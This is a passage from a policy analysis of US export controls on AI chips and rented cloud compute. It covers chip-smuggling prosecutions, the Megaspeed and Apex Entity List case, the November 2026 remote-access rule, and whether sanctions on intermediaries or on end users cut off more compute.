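| Few substitutes | Yes for the largest training runs, no for small jobs | Usually not | Probably not, but the data are poor |
| Slow replacement | Yes for a very large customer, if other providers are full | Usually not | Unknown, and existing chips keep working meanwhile |
| Visible replacement | Yes for a very large site | Rarely | Rarely |
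| Cooperation upstream | Weaker if it designs its own chips | Possible for new chips, weak for installed ones | Possible, if the supplier can identify the end user |

A small cloud firm would become harder to replace if larger ones refused the same customer. Spam merchants were in this position because most banks would not take them. Strict checks by hyperscalers could make the remaining willing providers into chokepoints for rejected customers, but only if dozens of small clouds were also unable or unwilling to help.

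When a developer's chip distributor closes, the developer only expands more slowly, unlike a merchant who loses its bank and stops earning at once. To do serious harm, a government would have to keep closing replacement distributors until the developer needed more chips than it had.

Compute probably differs most from the spam case in how easily a replacement supplier can be found. Every card payment to a spammer identified the acquiring bank, so one test purchase was enough to find a replacement bank. A chip designer gets no such record when someone rents its chips or a reseller passes them on. The exception is a customer that needs hundreds of thousands of chips in one place, because a data centre of that size is hard to hide.

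Upstream suppliers could in principle cooperate, since small clouds and distributors depend on Nvidia and the server makers at least as much as the banks depended on Visa. But Nvidia has less incentive to help. Visa could lose a few counterfeiters without much damage to its business, and brand owners did the detective work, whereas Nvidia earns its revenue from the chips it would have to withhold. A legal duty would therefore probably matter more than goodwill. Nvidia also has less hold over Google, which can use chips of its own design.

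### From criminal trade to lawful trade

The people in all these networks were breaking the law, or at least the card networks' rules, whereas most trade in compute is lawful. This changes how quickly customers can replace a supplier and how much harm removing one does.

Criminals have to find partners they can trust without attracting attention. The Italian smugglers relied heavily on relatives and existing mafia ties, which limited whom they could recruit. A lawful AI developer can approach every cloud provider openly, sign enforceable contracts and borrow money to pay for them. It should find a new supplier more easily than a smuggler would, provided that someone has capacity to sell. But lawful providers have more to lose than criminals do by disobeying a government, so fewer might take on a customer they were legally barred from serving.

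Mistakes would also do much more harm. Closing a counterfeiter's bank account did little harm to legitimate businesses, and the bank's other customers could carry on as before. Closing a large cloud provider would hurt all its lawful customers, some of whom might be less able than the intended target to pay for the remaining spare capacity.

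## What have US actions against chip and cloud intermediaries achieved?

Card networks could make a bank close a spammer's account within weeks, but the United States has no equally fast way to act on the firms that resell or rent AI chips. Since January 2025 it has tried a worldwide licensing scheme, criminal prosecutions, an Entity List entry for a large cloud company in Singapore, and a licence requirement for data centres that rent compute to Chinese firms. It never enforced the licensing scheme, and the Entity List entry and the data-centre licence requirement date only from November 2026.

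### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the licensing scheme, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (known as the AI Diffusion Rule), in the last week of the Biden administration. It extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and added a control on the weights (the learned parameters) of the most capable closed models. Exceptions allowed trade with trusted buyers.

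The exceptions divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies faced few limits, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo stayed almost completely shut out. Every other country had a default quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A US cloud company could build beyond the quotas if it kept at least three quarters of its AI compute in the United States and allied countries and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. Local providers mostly had to share their country's quota, so the rule would probably have made the largest US clouds even more important as a route to compute.

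The rule never had a chance to work. According to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025. Two days before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster attribute the reversal partly to protests from industry and US allies. BIS promised a replacement, but for the next eighteen months companies could not be sure which parts of the old rule still applied, because some of it had restated earlier guidance. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026.

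The Diffusion Rule provides no evidence about whether controls on intermediaries work, because its quotas did not cut off any developer's access to compute. Some buyers may have ordered early to beat the deadline.

### Prosecutions of resellers and server suppliers

Prosecutions have a longer record. Between August 2025 and March 2026, the US Justice Department announced four large cases, all involving chips or servers allegedly sent to China without a licence.

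| Case | What prosecutors alleged | Position when announced |
|---|---|---|
| California, August 2025 | Two people used a small company to ship chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Charges |
| Florida, November 2025 | Four people exported 400 A100 chips and tried to export newer ones in two further shipments | Charges |
| Texas, December 2025 | A company, Hao Global, and its owner exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips | Guilty pleas from both |
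| New York, March 2026 | Three people linked to the server maker Supermicro arranged sales of about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in South-East Asia, and at least $510 million of these went on to China | Charges, but not against Supermicro itself |

Of the four cases, only the one in Texas came with guilty pleas, and the charges in the other three are allegations. Singapore has also prosecuted intermediaries, charging three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million and alleging that they had misled the suppliers about who would use them.

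The amounts are large for criminal cases but small next to the estimated flow of compute to China. If an H100 and its share of a server cost $40,000, the $160 million in the Texas case and the $510 million in the New York case would come to about 17,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia compute equivalent to 300,000 to 1.6 million H100s reached mainland China in breach of US controls in 2024 and 2025, so these two cases would account for 1 to 6 per cent of it. If all $2.5 billion of servers in the New York case had gone to China, the share would rise to 4 to 22 per cent. Newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, which would raise these shares somewhat.

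Most of the chips had left by the time prosecutors acted, and convictions do not disable chips already running in Chinese data centres. The Florida case is a partial exception, because investigators disrupted the last two of the four shipments. In the Texas case, the authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

The formula for a merchant who keeps losing suppliers can be used to estimate roughly how much such cases interrupt the flow of chips. The Texas exports ran for about eight months. A buyer who always lost its reseller after eight months and took one month to find another would be without deliveries for 1/(1 + 8), or 11 per cent, of the time. Its stock of chips would still grow, but 11 per cent more slowly. The stock would shrink only if the authorities interrupted deliveries for so long that chips wore out faster than new ones arrived.

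Deterrence could matter more than the seized goods. A prison sentence for one reseller might persuade ten others to refuse suspicious orders, and nobody would observe those refusals. But the New York case shows a weakness in relying on large suppliers to police their customers. Prosecutors alleged that the defendants, who included a co-founder of Supermicro, deceived inspectors about where the servers were. If that is true, the company's compliance staff had to detect a scheme that a senior colleague was helping to run.

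### Smuggled chips and rented compute

Estimates of smuggling differ widely because nobody can count the shipments directly. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI's range is higher, partly because it covers two years. It measures computing power in H100 equivalents, so one Blackwell chip (the generation after the H100) counts as more than one unit. With a world total of about 16 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI's range implies that between 2 and 10 per cent of the world's AI compute went to China illegally.

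Even the lower end, 300,000 H100 equivalents, would be a lot for a single developer, since it is about the size of the largest data centres of late 2025. But the chips went to many buyers, and chips spread over dozens of sites are much less useful for frontier training than the same number in one place.

A Chinese company could also get compute without smuggling chips. BIS issued an advisory opinion in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Engineers in Shanghai could therefore generally log in to an H100 in Malaysia without a licence, even though shipping the chip to Shanghai required one.

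There is no comparable estimate of how much compute Chinese firms have rented abroad. BIS gave no figure when it announced its new rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Statistics on chip ownership do not help much, because they credit rented compute to the provider. The remaining evidence is reports of individual deals. For example, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

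The missing figure matters because the two routes can replace each other. If a campaign against resellers makes smuggling harder, and a Chinese developer rents enough compute in Malaysia to make up the loss, the campaign will look successful in the smuggling estimates even though the developer's total compute hasn't changed.

### Megaspeed and its customer Apex

The best test of action against a single intermediary is Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud company that was one of Nvidia's larger customers. A supplier refused to sell to it and the US added it to the Entity List, seventeen months apart.

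Megaspeed's growth depended on a customer, Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which signed a service agreement with it in January 2024. Bloomberg found in Singapore's corporate records and in customs data that Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance on 18 June 2024, and that Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the agreement let Megaspeed rent computing power to Alibaba and that the payment was a deposit. Such deposits are normal for neoclouds, which wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy chips.

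If the full $474 million deposit had gone on servers at $40,000 per H100, it would have bought about 12,000 chips. The true number could be larger, since a deposit is usually only part of a contract's price, or smaller, since $474 million is the maximum payment and a data centre has other costs.

An arrangement of this kind could be lawful under the 2024 rules if the chips stayed outside China and belonged to a firm that could legally receive them. But US investigators suspected that Megaspeed was passing chips on to China, and they opened an investigation in 2024. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that they asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list the following month. US officials and local law enforcement also inspected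 Megaspeed's premises in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

Nvidia, the upstream supplier, stopped selling about a year after the imports began and a month after the government asked for its sales records. It describes the halt as its own choice. The timing suggests that the request influenced it, but doesn't prove that Nvidia would otherwise have carried on selling. In the spam case, the card networks acted against their banks after a complaint and a test purchase.

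The listing took much longer. On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to the Entity List. Liang (2026), in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*, identifies the others as Megaspeed's parent company, Swiftdata, and affiliates in Malaysia and Thailand. BIS had to name each company because a listing does not automatically extend to legally separate subsidiaries. A hub that appears as one node in a market map can therefore consist of several companies, and its owners can register a new one that is not listed.

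Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the rule's reason for the listings, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. BIS did not find that any diversion had taken place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to "seek all legal avenues" to protect its rights. Bloomberg reported that it was unclear what findings about Apex had led to its listing.

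A test based on risk lets a government act before it can prove a crime, which is useful if a cloud company is moving chips quickly. But it also means an innocent company can lose its supply without a trial. The committee of departments that runs the list can add a firm by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

#### Why the listing took so long

*US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that four US departments had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months before it was listed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the delay by saying that "commerce has the pen", meaning that the Commerce Department drafts the listings. Senator Pete Ricketts, who had pressed for the listing, welcomed it and asked Commerce to explain the delay to Congress.

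Accounts differ on why Commerce's own inquiry stopped. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the inquiry stopped after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department, which is leading a criminal investigation, and adds that no charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed had been reported by 11 November. Both accounts could be true. On 17 November, the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published an unusual joint statement on an open investigation to correct what they called inaccurate information.

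If the Justice Department did ask for the pause, the case shows a conflict between prosecuting an intermediary and cutting off its supply. Prosecutors need time to collect evidence and may not want to alert a suspect, but cutting off supply works best early, before the suspect has received many chips. Megaspeed's imports began in June 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to it twelve months later, and the listing came seventeen months after that.

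#### What happened to the customers' compute?

Each step affected new chips more than the ones Megaspeed already had.

| Date | Step | Effect on new chips | Effect on installed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | US investigation opens | None by itself | None |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed | Megaspeed loses its main source | None, and renting them out remains lawful |
| 23 November 2026 | Entity List entry | Suppliers need a licence, which BIS will usually refuse | They keep running, but parts and updates become harder to get |
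| 17 February 2027 | Existing large rentals to Chinese firms need a licence under the remote-access rule | Not applicable | Megaspeed may have to end such rentals |

Nvidia's decision could have slowed the growth of Megaspeed's customers, but it did not take away any compute they were already using. The size of any slowdown depends on whether Megaspeed had chips on order and could buy Nvidia servers from other firms. There are no public figures for its customers' compute use before and after June 2025, so nobody outside the companies and the investigation can measure the effect.

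The listing goes further than Nvidia's refusal because it covers every supplier and every item subject to the US export regulations, including software and ordinary spare parts. Stanciuc notes that listed firms struggle to get parts and updates for equipment they already run. Hardware fails regularly in a cluster of thousands of chips, so the usable cluster would shrink if Megaspeed could not replace broken parts. That decline would take months or years and had hardly begun by early December 2026.

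The listing also complicates what happens if Megaspeed fails. Liang found that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian affiliate of Megaspeed, had pledged network and computer equipment to Apex as security under an agreement dated 18 June 2024, though Stanciuc describes the collateral as shares in Speedmatrix. In an ordinary bankruptcy, Apex might claim the collateral and gain control of some of the hardware. But Apex is now on the Entity List too, so transferring controlled chips to it would need a licence that BIS will probably refuse. Listing Apex, the customer, along with Megaspeed, the provider, therefore probably blocked one way for Apex to keep its compute.

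Alibaba's own forecast is the closest thing to evidence from a customer. ChinaTechNews reports that in mid-November Alibaba predicted that its AI revenue growth would slow temporarily in 2027 and recover by 2028. Alibaba was relying on chips it designed itself to soften the long-term effect of US limits on remote access. Because this is a company's prediction about all the limits together, we can't use it to isolate the effect of losing Megaspeed. It does suggest that Alibaba expects to replace foreign compute within a year or two. If Alibaba is right, Megaspeed is a temporary chokepoint at most.

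### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Listing one provider does not restrict the others, so Alibaba could in principle have signed the same kind of agreement with another cloud company. The remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to address this by applying to every data centre outside the United States.

The rule requires a supplier of advanced chips to get a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to firms from Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. It does not make renting itself an export. BIS decides each application case by case, which is milder than the presumption of denial for firms on the Entity List, so the rule does not ban large rentals to Chinese companies outright. How strict it is in practice will depend on BIS's decisions, which could change with relations between Washington and Beijing.

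The duty also continues after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for a local bank and later rents them to a Chinese developer, the change of use can require a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even if the firm holding the chips was not party to the original sale, and that putting US chips into a foreign-made server does not exempt them. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media, are exempt.

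#### How much compute is 12 million TPP?

The threshold equals about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s, which each have a TPP of about 36,000. INF Tech's reported deal in Indonesia for about 2,300 Blackwell chips would be about seven times the threshold. If Apex's deposit did buy 12,000 H100s, that would be about sixteen times the threshold.

A customer that stayed just below the limit could still do useful work. If 760 H100s ran for 100 days at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, which is about 989 trillion operations per second each, they would perform

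760 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about an eighth of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI has estimated for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. It is far too little to train a 2026 frontier model but enough to adapt an existing model or serve a modest number of users.

The threshold applies to a data centre or a group of linked ones, not to everything a customer rents worldwide. BIS treats data centres as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, including over digital connections. A provider therefore cannot avoid the rule by dividing a large cluster among buildings that work as one.

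The definition is less clear for a customer that rents from unrelated providers and combines the results itself. Frontier training is not yet practical this way, but as DiLoCo and similar methods improve, the rule's effect will depend more on what counts as a link. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting to BIS on the threshold and the method of adding up sites. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

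#### New licences for five countries

The rule also requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS cites a higher-than-normal risk of diversion in these countries and can add others later.

Firms with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the supplier meets reporting conditions. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports. Microsoft could thus receive chips for a data centre in Malaysia without the new country licence that a Malaysian cloud company would need. The exemption does not cover the data-centre requirement, so Microsoft would still need a licence to rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company.

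This will probably move business from local clouds to American ones. The market in these countries would become more concentrated, but in firms that US authorities can supervise more easily. Like the Diffusion Rule, the new rule strengthens the largest hubs and restricts smaller intermediaries, which is nearly the opposite of removing hubs.

The rule also tightens controls on chip manufacturing. BIS already presumes that certain advanced chips made by contract manufacturers are data-centre chips that need a licence, unless the manufacturer or packaging company can show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer is in a country that faces a licence requirement. This makes it harder for a Chinese firm to have its own advanced chips made abroad, which would be an obvious response to losing access to rented ones.

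#### What the first weeks can show

By 5 December 2026 the rule had been in force for sixteen days. Data centres that were already serving Chinese firms above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and could lawfully continue while they applied. A Chinese developer that was training its model in Malaysia before the rule took effect could probably still train it there. Continued access in these weeks is therefore not evidence that the rule has failed, and a sudden drop would more likely be due to providers' nervousness than to the licence requirement itself.

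No one can judge the rule until BIS has decided its first licence applications, providers have either ended or continued their contracts after February, and any customers they drop have looked for compute elsewhere. An evaluation would then need to compare the customers' total compute, including smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and rentals below the threshold, with what they would have had without the rule.

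BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List four days after the remote-access rule took effect, so if Alibaba rents less from it in 2027, it will be especially hard to tell which measure was responsible. The two measures may also interact. BIS would normally review a licence for a large rental case by case, but it presumes denial for companies on the Entity List, so Megaspeed is less likely to get one than an unlisted provider with the same customer.

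### Reactions from governments and industry

Host governments can make these measures much stronger or weaker, because US officials cannot search a data centre in Johor or Singapore without local help. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and listed possible penalties, including import restrictions and stricter treatment under US export rules.

Malaysia had started to tighten its own controls before the new rule. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export, tranship or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin, and companies must notify the authorities 30 days in advance. This addresses chips that pass through Malaysia, but it does not restrict a Malaysian data centre that keeps its chips and rents them to a Chinese customer, which is the trade the remote-access rule covers.

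Singapore is investigating Megaspeed under its own laws. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong promised "very firm enforcement actions" against companies that break them, according to ChinaTechNews, but described the Singaporean and American inquiries as separate. An earlier Singaporean investigation of Megaspeed's former chief executive had found no basis for further prosecution. Wong said the chips had only been in transit through Singapore to other countries, and that his government was asking US authorities for more information. A company on the US list can therefore remain free to operate in Singapore unless prosecutors find that it also broke Singaporean law.

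Industry lawyers have focused as much on past rentals as on future ones. In the text of the rule, BIS makes claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese firms were legal, which Morrison Foerster calls significant but contestable. Providers that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions only have to change their future contracts if those opinions protected them, but they could face penalties for business they believed was lawful if BIS is right that some earlier deployments broke the rules.

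Other criticism concerns who wrote the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with both ordering and drafting it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The objection is partly about procedure, but it is also practical, because BIS publicly distanced itself from the rule in November and will still have to interpret the threshold, decide licence applications and investigate violations.

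## Does sanctioning end users disrupt access less?

The random deletions that left a scale-free network almost intact give no reason to expect sanctions on individual end users to fail. The hub argument that such sanctions achieve little is based on an analogy with those simulations, which measured the effect on the nodes that remained. Each deleted node lost all its links. A government that wants to deprive one developer of compute without affecting anyone else would want both results. Whether the sanctions succeed depends on whether the developer really loses its suppliers, and for how long.

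### Listings of Chinese developers and server makers

On 16 January 2025 BIS added Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of large language models, to the Entity List. The reason BIS gave in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, was that Zhipu's AI research advances China's military modernisation. The listing names ten Zhipu companies in five cities and applies the usual presumption of denial to licence applications.

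BIS listed another 80 organisations from several countries that March. One aim, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), was to restrict China's ability to acquire high-performance computing for military use. Its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) covers 12 of the 80. These include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that develops large models; six subsidiaries of the server and cloud company Inspur; and Nettrix, a manufacturer linked to the server maker Sugon. Inspur and Nettrix supply hardware to other organisations, so the Entity List does not target only end users.

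It is hard to tell how much these listings reduced anyone's access to compute. US rules already required a licence to send the most advanced chips to any Chinese buyer, so Zhipu's listing mainly affected weaker chips, software and parts. The listing also may not have stopped Zhipu from renting chips abroad, because BIS had long treated rented computing power as outside the export regulations.

### Subsidiaries and the affiliates rule

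A listing can also miss much of the company it targets. When a listed company can buy through an unlisted one, its replacement time is close to zero. BIS listed the parent company Inspur Group on 2 March 2023 but did not add the six subsidiaries until 25 March 2025. Until then, US suppliers could generally sell the subsidiaries any chip that the country-wide rules allowed. The China newsletter Sinocism called this a known loophole and predicted that closing it would reduce the revenue of big US chip firms, which suggests that the subsidiaries were still buying a lot. Sugon had been listed since 2019, nearly six years before Nettrix was added.

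BIS wrote the Affiliates Rule to solve this problem. The rule automatically extends a listing to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed firms, so BIS doesn't have to find and name each subsidiary. BIS published the rule on 30 September 2025 and suspended it for a year on 10 November. It was in force for about six weeks, too little time to measure any effect. In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

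The reason for the delay was diplomatic. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the extension as part of the trade truce. China has a similar list, which bars some US companies from trading with China or making new investments there. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that China suspended some of those measures for a further two months from 10 November, so the two suspensions end at about the same time.

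Diplomacy has held up individual listings too. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the committee in charge of the list approved more than 100 additions in 2025, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. By June 2026 the administration had still not listed them because it was wary of escalating tensions with Beijing. BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than ten years according to *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026), a Chinese account of the same Reuters report.

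These delays count against relying on end-user listings, though they don't show that listings fail once they take effect. Action against an intermediary can stall in the same way, as the slow listing of Megaspeed shows.

### Rules that cover a whole country

Listing a company restricts nearly everything it might buy from US suppliers. A country-wide rule restricts a particular product for every buyer in the country, so a buyer cannot avoid it by registering a new company. The disadvantage is that the rule applies equally to a hospital and a weapons laboratory unless officials distinguish between them when they review licences.

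In January 2026 BIS relaxed the country-wide rule for some chips. Until then it had presumed denial for all advanced AI chips going to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The Nvidia H200 qualifies, since it is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory and has the same TPP of nearly 16,000. The newer B200, at about 36,000, does not. To qualify for the milder review, an exporter must meet several conditions:

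- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports to China will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them.
- The total computing power of that product sent to China and Macau is at most 50 per cent of the total shipped to US customers for use in the United States.
- The chips are not for military use, and no company on the Entity List is a party to the sale or will get remote access to them.
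- The buyer checks its own customers. The exporter also gives BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance.

The 50 per cent cap limits the total China can receive, but it would allow one developer to receive all of it. If US customers had received a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China, an amount of compute within Epoch AI's range for what reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. The cap also counts shipments of each product separately from the day it first shipped, so the limit for a chip stops rising when American customers move on to a newer one.

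The rule also made the Entity List more important. When BIS presumed denial for everyone in China, a listing made little difference to a developer's chances of buying an H200. Now an unlisted developer has some chance of getting a licence, while Zhipu, which is listed, has none. Zhipu is also barred from renting H200s from a Chinese cloud company that received them under the new policy. The delay over DeepSeek therefore weakens the policy in practice, although DeepSeek could still fail the military-use test. A senior State Department official has said that the company supported China's military and intelligence operations.

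These conditions would be hard to enforce inside China. A Chinese cloud company has little reason to turn away a Chinese developer on behalf of the US government, apart from the risk of losing future shipments, and US officials have few ways to check whether it has. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies abroad, so a Chinese company could have a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in its own data centre in Malaysia.

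### What happens to listed companies?

The broadest evidence on the effects of listing comes from company accounts. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) used data from 2012 to 2024 to measure how much each Chinese company changed after BIS listed it. They then subtracted the change over the same years in similar companies that were listed later or never. They attribute the remaining difference to the listing.

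| Measure | Average change over the five years after listing |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −58% |
| Cash | −51% |
| Total assets | −36% |
| Employees | −33% |
| Profit and solvency | No statistically significant change |

The drop in revenue grew from 35 per cent after one year to 82 per cent after five, though only companies listed before 2020 had five years of data. Revenue fell fastest in the electronics and computer industries.

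If these estimates are right, sanctioning end users one by one affects each of them far more than the analogy with random deletion suggests. But the sample is small and unusual. Of 1,227 listed companies with addresses in China, only 149 had enough data. A company needed at least three years of accounts after its listing to be included, so any that went bankrupt quickly would be missing, which weakens the finding on solvency. The listed companies in the sample had average revenues of only about 700 million yuan (roughly $100 million) before listing, so the results may not apply to a company the size of Alibaba.

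A more serious problem for the question about compute is that Albertson and colleagues could not tell whether listed companies set up new companies to get around the controls. If a listed company moves its business to an unlisted affiliate, its own revenue falls, but the group as a whole loses much less. Inspur's unlisted subsidiaries are an example of this problem.

Other research suggests that listed companies do find replacements. Crosignani and co-authors, cited by Albertson and colleagues, found that Chinese companies replaced lost US suppliers with others in China and elsewhere. Investors seem to expect this. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports that after a listing, share prices of the company's US suppliers fell 2.93 per cent relative to what the market would predict, while those of its Chinese suppliers rose 3.48 per cent. Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024) find that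 listing also stimulates innovation in the listed companies, although the evidence on patents is mixed. Frontier chips should be harder to replace than most goods because so few companies can make them.

#### The Russian comparison

Findings on Russian companies sanctioned after the 2014 invasion of Ukraine are less consistent. In the literature Albertson and colleagues review, Ahn and Ludema (2020) found that sanctioned companies lost large amounts of revenue, assets and jobs, while other researchers found small or short-lived effects. Nigmatulina (2025) found that sanctioned companies imported less but their revenue and capital rose. One explanation is that the Russian government compensated them with subsidies, contracts and loans.

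These studies cover Russian companies in general, not chip buyers, and many of the sanctions blocked access to US assets and dollar payments rather than to particular goods. They are therefore weak evidence about how quickly a sanctioned chip buyer finds another supplier. Nigmatulina's result shows that a company's revenue can rise while its access to foreign goods falls. China could likewise keep a sanctioned developer solvent with public money, but that money would help it train larger models only if someone could sell or rent it chips. None of these studies measures compute, as a study of compute sanctions would have to.

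### A comparison with invented numbers

Since nobody has measured both approaches on the same scale, an invented example can at least show what the comparison depends on. Suppose a government can either stop a cloud provider from serving anyone or list five developers. The provider rents out 40 units of compute, and its customers take six months to replace them. The developers use 4 units each, from various providers, and take three months to restore their supply after a listing. If a measure cuts off *Q* units, and users replace all of them after *τ* months, the average loss over a period of *T* months is

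*Q* × *τ*/*T*

Over 24 months, closing the provider denies its customers an average of 40 × 6/24 = 10 units, while listing the five developers denies them an average of 20 × 3/24 = 2.5 units. If the provider's customers could replace it in six weeks, closing it would also deny an average of only 2.5 units. Because the provider supplies twice as much compute as the five developers use, closing it denies more only if its customers take more than half as long to recover as the developers do.

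The total also doesn't show who loses the compute. Suppose the five developers rent 10 of their 20 units from this provider, and other customers rent the provider's remaining 30.

| Measure | Units cut off | Replacement time | Average loss, all users | Average loss, the five developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the provider | 40 | 6 months | 10 | 2.5 |
| Close the provider, fast replacement | 40 | 6 weeks | 2.5 | 0.6 |
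| Make the provider refuse the five | 10 | 3 months | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| List the five | 20 | 3 months | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| List the five, no replacement available | 20 | More than 24 months | 20 | 20 |

If replacement takes six months, the five developers lose as much access when the provider is closed as when they are listed. Customers the government did not want to stop lose the other 7.5 units.

The example's replacement times probably favour closing the provider. Its customers could lawfully move to any competitor with spare capacity, but law-abiding suppliers would have to refuse a listed developer any goods or services the listing covered. If suppliers complied and the listing also covered rentals, three months would be far too short an estimate of the developer's replacement time. But a listed developer with an unlisted subsidiary might need only days, and a very large provider's customers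 might need more than six months if its competitors were full.

The volume and the replacement time in the formula cannot be calculated from network position. The example also assumes that access stops immediately, but a ban on sales of new chips would not have that effect.

### Who is refused, and who does the refusing?

Acting on intermediaries and acting on end users partly overlap, because most measures against intermediaries contain an end-user rule. A cloud provider cannot refuse the wrong customers until someone has defined who they are. The remote-access rule of November 2026, for example, restricts customers, but BIS requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate whether those customers have direct or indirect owners in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

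The January 2026 rule works similarly, since exporters must find out who will use the chips remotely and exclude listed companies. The Affiliates Rule, if BIS revives it, would formally restrict end users, but exporters would have to trace their buyers' ownership to comply.

Even listing an intermediary depends on defining which users are forbidden. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes BIS's concern about diversion of chips to "unauthorized end uses or end users". If no end user were off limits, passing chips on would not be a problem. Only a measure that cuts off everyone, or a limit on total volume such as the 50 per cent cap, avoids judging individual customers.

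A government therefore has to decide who may not have compute and, separately, who must enforce that decision. Simulated hub removal involves neither decision, because deleting a node cuts off all its neighbours alike. The strongest reason to involve large providers is that they can identify customers and refuse them, which doesn't depend on whether removing a provider would fragment the network.

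### Precision, burden, evidence and numbers

A listing is the most precise measure on paper because it applies to named companies, but suppliers often go further than the law requires. Crosignani and co-authors found that US exporters that lost a Chinese customer to a listing stopped exporting to Chinese companies altogether, and that their profits and employment suffered. Rules based on ownership are broader by design. The remote-access rule covers a Chinese games company that rents enough compute as well as a military contractor. Closing a provider is the least precise of these measures.

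The burden on lawful customers follows a similar pattern. A listing requires suppliers to check names against a public list, which takes little work, although tracing hidden owners takes much more. Under gatekeeping, every large customer may have to document who owns it, including the great majority with nothing to hide. But those customers keep their access, which they would lose if the provider closed.

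The Entity List applies the same legal standard of evidence to developers and cloud companies. Bureau of Industry and Security officials and the other departments on the committee need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company acts against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The case against Zhipu concerned the purpose of its AI research. For a cloud company, investigators may instead have to find out who its customers are and where its chips went, and much of that information is in the company's own records. A rule based on ownership needs no evidence of wrongdoing, only proof of where a customer's parent company is headquartered.

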